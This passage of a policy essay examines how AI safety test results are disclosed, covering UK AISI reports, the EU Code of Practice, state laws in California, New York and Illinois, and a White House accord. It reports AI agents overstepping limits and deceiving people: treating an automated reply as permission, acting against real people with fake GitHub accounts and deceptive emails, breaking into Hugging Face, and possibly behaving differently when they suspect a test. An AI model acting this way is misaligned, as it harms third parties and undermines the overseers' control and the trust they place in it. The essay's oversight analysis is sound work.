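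The model often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer could learn from this that an agent's request for permission is a poor safeguard unless a person answers it.

The institute considers the test's main weakness to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. That could bias the result in either direction, since a model might behave better because it suspects a test, or attack more freely because it thinks the targets are fake.

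The blog post describes the types of attack, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers, using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and slipping malicious code into open-source projects. People who run these projects can use the descriptions to spot attacks, while attackers learn little new. A technical report accompanies the post.

Customers could learn of the problem before the institute published its account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* discussed the finding the next day. The institute published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model's release. It had tested the model before release, so the delay affected only what the public could read.

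### Publishing its own mistakes

The institute has also disclosed failures in its own testing. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by a Mythos model and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agents created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

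OpenAI published its own account of the same test, and both it and the institute count two actions by OpenAI's model. OpenAI adds that the testers had given the agents live internet access without explaining how they could use it, and that the institute sees this as a possible cause. This suggests that the institute wasn't only protecting its reputation, since it could have blamed the models.

UK AISI's newest report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), appeared on 1 December and covers a harder network, "Zero Energy". The testers had not planted a way in. They had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

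However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the institute had set up a router incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network also had no security staff, and some Windows protections were off. The result is still impressive, because the models had no passwords and had to devise new techniques. But a reader who knew only the score would overestimate the result, and the institute's own review had missed the router error. If testers miss a mistake like this in a private test, it can remain there for a long time because nobody else can look.

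### What the open-source software lets outsiders reproduce

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as intended users. Inspect gives a model tasks, manages its conversations and tools, and grades the results. The institute later released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect, along with tools for studying records of agents' work.

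A university laboratory can use this software to run a public test on a publicly available model, with the same settings as the institute, and see whether it gets a similar score. The laboratory can also look for errors in the software that would distort everyone's results.

The laboratory cannot reproduce the Mythos Preview result in this way, because it would need a copy of The Last Ones and access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners. Money is a lesser obstacle, since a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost only $168. Reading Inspect's code would not have revealed the wrongly configured router either, because the mistake was in the private network.

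Another government tester can provide a partial check. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 was four months. The agreement is reassuring, although the two institutes work together closely and may share some blind spots.

### What the trend report gains and loses

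UK AISI published its first trend report, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drawing on two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. The report combines results from these systems to show overall progress, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Pooling results across models makes it easier to publish sensitive findings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. Publishing that result for a particular model could show a would-be attacker which one to use. Pooling also gives companies less reason to object to publication. In addition, one lucky run affects a trend less than it affects a single model's score.

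The drawback is that no developer is held accountable for the result. A reader who learns that AI helps novices with dangerous biology cannot tell which company's model did so, or whether the company has fixed the problem. An average can also improve while one developer's safeguards get worse. The report uses only subsets of the full task collection. The institute calls these subsets representative, but outsiders cannot check that.

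Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. She may be right about its scale. The pooled results show the trend, which is mostly what a government needs to decide how urgently to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. But pooling removes the results for individual models, which a hospital would need to choose between two of them.

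### Who decides what appears

The institute chooses which results to publish, and its choices leave gaps. No title or summary in its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 names a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although a minister had told Parliament that the institute had early access to Google DeepMind's recent core models. The 2026 reports on named models focus on cyber capabilities and misbehaviour, while biology appears mainly in pooled results and in studies of specialised tools.

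The institute may have innocent reasons for not publishing. Companies can defend themselves against a cyberattack once they know about it, whereas details about biological weapons mostly help attackers. The institute may also have found nothing remarkable in Google's models. But when no report appears, a reader can't tell whether the institute found no problem, found one and kept it private, or never ran the test. A list of completed tests, even without scores, would show whether the test was run.

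The institute might go easy on companies whose cooperation it needs. The best evidence against this comes from the two Astra reports. After the institute published its unfavourable finding in September, OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The tests ran from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. But this is one case with one company, and outsiders would not know if the institute had softened or dropped reports to protect its access.

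The institute also depends on the British government, which funds it and employs its staff. Leung, its technology chief, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That gives the institute's findings a route to the top of government, but makes it less independent of ministers than a separate regulator might be.

### Findings that bind nobody

OpenAI already had the institute's finding on supply-chain attacks when it released GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't prove that the company ignored the finding, because the institute had tested the model without its filters and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. But if those safeguards had been inadequate, the institute could only have advised OpenAI to delay the release.

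Developers sometimes act on the institutes' advice. OpenAI says its voluntary work with the two institutes has led to stronger safeguards. In its most detailed example, the US institute, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. A developer has its own reasons to fix flaws like these, because they endanger paying customers, but it has less reason to delay a profitable model because of a risk to everyone else.

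Published findings can also influence people outside AI companies. On the day of the Zero Energy report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises organisations on computer security, told them to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It advised installing security updates on exposed systems within hours, not days. A confidential report to OpenAI would not have given British hospitals or banks a reason to take these steps.

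Critics of the voluntary approach think public warnings are not enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that Britain and several other countries had set up safety institutes while choosing not to make binding rules for advanced AI. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Unlike UK AISI, a regulator with the right powers could demand access and delay a release. But it might be no more open unless the law also required publication. The European Union and some American states already require publication of parts of developers' safety work.

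## European and state laws that require a public version

UK AISI chooses what to publish about its tests, and British law does not require developers to publish their safety work. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws. All four require a developer to write a detailed account of how it manages the gravest risks from its models, but allow it to remove sensitive parts before publication. The laws differ on who sees the full account and whether the developer must disclose that it removed anything.

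### What developers send to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones such as help with biological weapons. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a code for the industry whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a method in its Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies.

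The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs the Code, which is voluntary. A company that refuses to sign has to satisfy the Commission's AI Office in some other way. Signatories can still be in breach, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

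A signatory must give the AI Office two documents. The first is a framework, which sets out the company's general policy. It defines tiers of risk, outlines the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of giving the framework final approval.

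The second document is a Model Report, due by the time a model goes on the market. It has to contain, among other things:

- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the effort to draw out the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks
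- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
- any available reports by outside testers, as far as confidentiality allows

The random samples are a sensible precaution, because a company could otherwise choose flattering examples. Readers of UK AISI's reports on Mythos Preview lack much of this material, such as records of what the model did.

The company must also tell the AI Office how it decided to release the model and whether outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision. If an American developer restricted a model because the US government asked it to, as may have happened with GPT-5.6, the AI Office should learn of it. But the Code lets developers redact the Model Report when a national security law requires it, so a classified score on the NSA's benchmark could be missing even from the AI Office's copy.

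### When the public gets a summary

The public receives much less information. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories publish summarised versions of both documents "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. The company may remove anything that would make its safeguards less effective, as well as sensitive commercial information.

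AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* overstates the duty to publish these summaries when it presents them as compulsory and as a basis for public scrutiny. The company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and it need not publish at all for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an established one. Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline and does not require the company to mark or explain what it removed, so a summary that leaves out a whole category of tests could look complete.

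Leading companies publish their frameworks. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's measures. Meta had published its framework although it refused to sign the Code, so the Code is not the only reason companies publish. For information about individual models, readers mostly depend on system cards, since no full Model Report appears to be public.

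### What the Commission can demand

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can request information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

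For at least ten years after a model goes on the market, signatories must keep further records ready for the AI Office, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards. Officials can therefore compare a public summary with the full report, and the report with the underlying records. If they still have doubts, they can examine the model itself. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel developers to provide reports, records or access to a model.

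Outsiders can't observe those steps because Article 78 of the Act protects the confidentiality of what companies submit. On the four questions for meaningful oversight, Europeans can learn the rule because the Code is public, and the Commission can impose consequences for a failure. Europeans have to rely on the AI Office for the other two questions, whether the company followed the rule and whether its tests were sound. They have little basis yet for judging how well the Office does this, because by December it had held its powers for only four months.

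### California's rule on explained redactions

California's Senate Bill 53 emphasizes the public document more. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" developers, whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, have the heaviest duties.

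A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of using its own models internally. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The company must also comply with its framework, so promises that were once voluntary become enforceable, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

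When the company deploys a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside testers took part. A system card can serve as this report. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party for use. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can give a model to CAISI without publishing anything. Giving it to a bank as a trusted partner probably does count, because the bank would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. If so, California requires a public report when a limited release begins, even though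 the federal government will not say which models it has treated as covered. A developer could argue that its partners are mainly testing the model, and the law does not settle the question.

The redaction rule is the most useful part of SB 53 for designing a similar system. A developer may remove text only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

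This works somewhat like the Vaughn index in a FOIA lawsuit. Suppose a company removes the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous and writes that publishing it would help others game the test. Readers learn that a score exists and why the company removed it, and can judge whether that reason is plausible. A journalist or legislator can then ask about it. The European summary doesn't give them this information to start from.

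#### Confidential reports and pooled figures

SB 53 also requires reports that are not made public and are exempt from the California Public Records Act. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries cover a period of internal use that the covered-model framework largely misses, if officials do prefer to review models close to launch. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

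The definition of an incident is narrow. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in may have counted only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in that way.

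From January 2027, the emergency office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, pooled information on the incidents it has reviewed. The state's Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. As with UK AISI's trend report, the drawback of pooling is that readers can't tell which company had the problem. Anonymising may also work less well here, because only a few companies are large enough for the law's main duties. Even an anonymous description could identify one of them, so officials may write very little.

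### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of SB 53, including the redaction rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) differs from California's in ways that matter to outsiders. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The annual report, which starts in 2028, can include anything officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it does not expose trade secrets or endanger security.

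New York also creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The largest developers have to file disclosure statements with the office and pay its running costs, according to BillTrack50. These payments could give it steadier funding than CAISI has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, now *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within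 30 days, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to proving that its procedures work. An auditor inside the company can check whether it ran the tests it promised and whether a redaction protects a trade secret or just hides something embarrassing. Six AI companies have since accepted outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord, but Illinois will be able to fine a company that skips its audit.

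The rest of the Illinois law starts in stages, with incident reporting beginning in January 2027. The framework duty starts in 2028 along with the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and transparency reporting also starts that year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law also requires machine-readable summaries to make companies' claims about their models easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

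| | EU (Code and AI Act) | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Public version | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Framework and a report at release | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
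| Sent to officials | Full framework and Model Report | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | As in California, with faster incident reports | Incident reports and audit documents |
| Rule on removals | No duty to explain them | Explain them and keep the full text for five years | As in California | Keep the full text for five years |
| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

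### A published framework beside the law

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the Future of Life Institute used, is a good test of how much these laws require. OpenAI wrote it before SB 53 passed, so any gaps are not violations.

OpenAI's framework does well on thresholds. It tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities, and defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each in words. A model reaches the High level in cyber if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model also concerns cyber ability, but it is classified. OpenAI's definitions give an attacker no instructions, so a government could probably publish a similar description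 and keep the benchmark and scores secret.

OpenAI's framework is weaker on some risks that California's SB 53 names. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that escape their developer's control. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks, along with a model's ability to undermine safeguards, among its "research categories", for which it set no High or Critical level. Outsiders can spot this gap and press OpenAI about it because the framework is public.

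SB 53 probably would not force OpenAI to fill the gap. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company has to describe its approach to thresholds, but that approach can be to have none for a certain risk. OpenAI promised outside testing for cases where it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and an honest description of that policy would probably satisfy the law too.

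OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. A company that used such a clause would still be following its framework, so requiring companies to follow their frameworks is less effective when the frameworks contain such clauses.

### Do the public documents tell outsiders enough?

There is little evidence on whether companies comply. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched companies' public documents for passages that matched the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the Code is practical and that much of it codified existing practices. But the study did not check whether companies did what they described, and nobody seems to have published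 a systematic test of compliance with the final Code or with SB 53.

One objection is that documents written to meet a legal requirement become formulaic. SB 53 may encourage this by punishing companies that break their own frameworks. A company that promises "two weeks of testing by outside experts" can be punished for giving them nine days, while one that promises "appropriate external input" is safe. New York could counter this if officials use the law's demand for detail and their power to write rules. Test results are less likely than policies to become formulaic because they differ between models. This gives the European Model Report, which must include methods, scores and samples, an advantage over California's summaries.

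Critics can also object that the company writes its own account. California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban would be easier to enforce against a lie than against a selective choice of benchmarks, like DeepSeek's for V4 Pro. The European power to examine a model and the Illinois audit address the objection better, since both let someone other than the company check the account.

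California's SB 53 relies mainly on insiders. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Insiders could expose selective reporting that no outsider would notice, but only if they are willing to come forward. The new protections do not cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents.

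SB 53 allows redactions on broad grounds. A company could describe almost any detail of a dangerous-capability test as a trade secret or a threat to public safety, and it can explain a redaction less fully when the explanation itself would be sensitive. Redactions must be necessary, but no official checks this before publication. The law also gives officials no express right to see the full text on request. To get it, the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or sue, and nobody else can sue over a violation. By contrast, someone who doubts a federal agency's redactions can challenge them in court.

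In Europe, the regulator already has the full text, so a company takes a much greater risk if it dishonestly removes something from the public summary. But the public may not know that anything was removed. In California, the company must tell readers what kind of information is missing, but it keeps the missing text. The two rules would work better together, because the regulator would have a complete copy and everyone else would have an explanation of each removal. The rules are compatible, so a company that operates in both places could voluntarily do this with a single document.

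*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic later supported the stricter Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have considered an audit against their own frameworks tolerable, or preferred three similar state laws to many different ones. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will not build separate models for each state.

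### Whether the laws will last

None of these laws had been repealed or overturned by early December 2026, though New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws for a year. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that federal rules already displace some of them. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Congress has not passed bills that would require audits and incident reports nationally, according to Tam's *United States*.

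The FRONTIER Act is the most direct threat to these state laws. As introduced in July, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). All three state laws cover risk transparency and incident reporting, and the Illinois law also requires outside audits. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would preserve state laws that protect the public better than the federal one, but she had not released the full text.

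At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The cost argument is weaker for the laws discussed here, because their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and their texts are very similar.

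SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. CAISI's unpublished agreements with developers may not count as contracts. But if one is binding and bars a developer from revealing what federal testers found, it could override California's publication requirement, and Californians could not read that clause.

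## The White House accord: public promises, private audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Unlike the framework for covered frontier models, the accord is public. Trump posted it on his social network, and KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* puts its length at 308 words. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the accord attaches no such penalty to the companies' safety promises. The companies promised outside audits but did not promise to publish them.

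### What the companies promised

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company is supposed to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from breaking into computer systems
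- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and sees that the company acts on them

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what an audit can show. The company decides what its controls are for, and the auditor checks whether they do that, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

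The four layers do not give evaluators the power to blow the whistle or specify that they must work inside the company. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, nevertheless reported that the companies had agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The confusion may come from earlier offers by two of the companies, which went further than the accord on this point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for permanent embedded evaluators in mid-September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also committed to them, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

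The accord set no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December, after officials met the six companies, as CNA reported.

| Date | Step | What would let an outsider check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor | The company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place | The announcement itself |
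| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls | The company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim, not a commitment) | The company confirms that the committee met |

These dates are the most useful addition to the accord so far, because whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a clear question of fact. Only the second step requires the company to tell the public anything.

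### Who gets to read an audit

Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee. Neither the accord nor the December statement, as CNA reported it, requires a company to publish the report, send it to the government or reveal that the auditor found a problem. Illinois will require large developers to publish redacted audit reports, but the audit requirement doesn't start until 2028.

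The need to protect hazardous details and encourage candour can justify keeping a full report private, but it does not explain why a company should withhold the auditor's name, the audit's scope or its overall conclusion. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology. As things stand, that confidence would rest on a company's own statement that it had been audited.

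Representative Ro Khanna, who had earlier questioned the halt to CAISI's reports, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered that security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Sacks has a point, because the threat of punishment gives a board a reason to listen to its auditor. But Khanna's proposal would also warn someone outside the company when the board ignores its auditor, which the threat of punishment does not do.

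### The argument that a public promise is enforceable

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The usual argument that it is also at least partly legally binding relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Commission has long used it against companies that break their own privacy policies. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said of the accord that once a company publicly commits to something, the FTC can treat a failure to follow through as deception. He called this the primary enforcement mechanism he knew of.

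The libertarian Cato Institute thinks this arrangement may be better than ordinary regulation. Companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes, while the threat of an FTC case gives the government "enough teeth to punish bad actors". Cato adds that audits can reveal flaws before anyone is harmed and, if harm occurs, can help a court tell recklessness from an accident.

Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's three-part test for deception. The Commission must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

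#### Did the companies make a promise?

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated national security agreements with companies doubts that the accord contains an agreement. The official points out that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove such a statement false. The companies use the firm word "will" only when they agree to meet regularly about standards.

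This reading is too harsh, because near the end the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". An FTC lawyer would probably base a case on that sentence. The December dates are more precise, but they come from a White House statement about what the companies agreed to. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company repeated those dates on its own website or in a sales document.

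#### Would a broken promise mislead customers, and would they care?

If a company says it has hired an outside auditor when it has not, the statement is misleading because a reasonable customer would believe it. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to test, because customers may understand the word in many ways and the company can defend almost any of them.

The last part of the test may be the easiest for the Commission. Mehta thinks the companies' biggest incentive to keep their promises is that people will use AI more readily if they trust it. The companies themselves wrote that the controls and audits would give customers confidence, so they would struggle to argue later that customers did not care about them.

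### Could the Commission prove its case from unpublished audits?

The FTC may be able to obtain audits that the public cannot read. It can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents and testimony. It is already investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents.

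If the Commission had an audit report, its strongest case would be against selective disclosure. Suppose a company announces that an independent auditor has reviewed its controls but omits that the auditor found them failing. The Commission could compare the announcement with the report and argue that the omission misled customers. It would have a much weaker case against a company that said nothing about its audit. The threat of a deception case therefore gives companies some reason to say less.

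The FTC also needs a reason to investigate, which might come from an incident, an employee or a leak. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported from company emails that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Without such a source, the FTC would not know which unpublished audit to ask for, but a published summary could give it a lead.

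Even a report that the Commission obtains may prove little. The auditor measures controls against the company's own intentions, so controls can pass without being robust, and minor faults do not show that the company lied. A company could also hire the auditor through its lawyers and claim that the report is privileged legal advice. Courts do not always accept such claims, but arguing over them takes time. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks".

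The penalty for a first offence is also modest. The Commission can usually order a company to stop the deception, but it can seek fines mainly when the company breaks that order. Cato points out that nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether officials could respond with export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June. It worries that this uncertainty leaves the executive branch free to punish companies with little justification.

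The public might still not see the audit. The FTC Act exempts from FOIA the documents that companies are compelled to hand over, so outsiders would learn mostly what the Commission put in a complaint or settlement. Private lawsuits might also reveal it, since plaintiffs can demand relevant documents from the company they are suing. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. But private plaintiffs must sue under a law other than the FTC Act, and judges often let companies keep sensitive documents under seal.

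#### Would the Commission want to bring a case?

The evidence is mixed on whether the FTC would act against a company that broke a promise about audits. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told the agency to review its earlier investigations for theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation. However, Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. A broken audit promise resembles those cases, but it concerns the company's conduct rather than its product's abilities.

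FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has said he will strictly enforce existing law, and he is a vice chair of the White House task force that is considering how liability laws apply to AI companies. He has also warned that large companies may use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. Duball noted that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Because the president signed the accord himself, a case against a signatory would embarrass the White House as well as the company.

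Former FTC chair Lina Khan does not think the accord is enough. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to help regulate AI. Cato's article cites no case in which the Commission enforced the similar voluntary pledges that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that officials recognised at the time that pledges alone would not be enough, and that President Biden followed them with an executive order for that reason.

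The FTC could plausibly enforce the narrow promises, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date. It would have great difficulty enforcing the broad promise of robust controls, which has more to do with whether a model is safe.

### Vague standards

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms, according to Nautilus. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposes no way to measure them. The accord also has no technical standards for what an auditor must test, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* observes.

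Supporters reply that detailed rules would soon be outdated, and that the companies have agreed to keep writing standards together. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". The deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards gives this argument some support. But those standards are internal, so each company may write its own, and outsiders could not compare them unless the companies published them.

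Joint standards would be easier to compare, but writing them carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Publishing the standards would help outsiders tell a safety rule from an agreement not to compete, but it would not remove the legal risk.

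The standards also would not cover every company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The FTC cannot accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made. Cato raises the same problem about future developers and suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as an industry standard, though that would take years of litigation.

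### Companies that choose their own auditors

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The accord requires the auditor to be independent but does not define independence, and it lets the company choose its own auditor.

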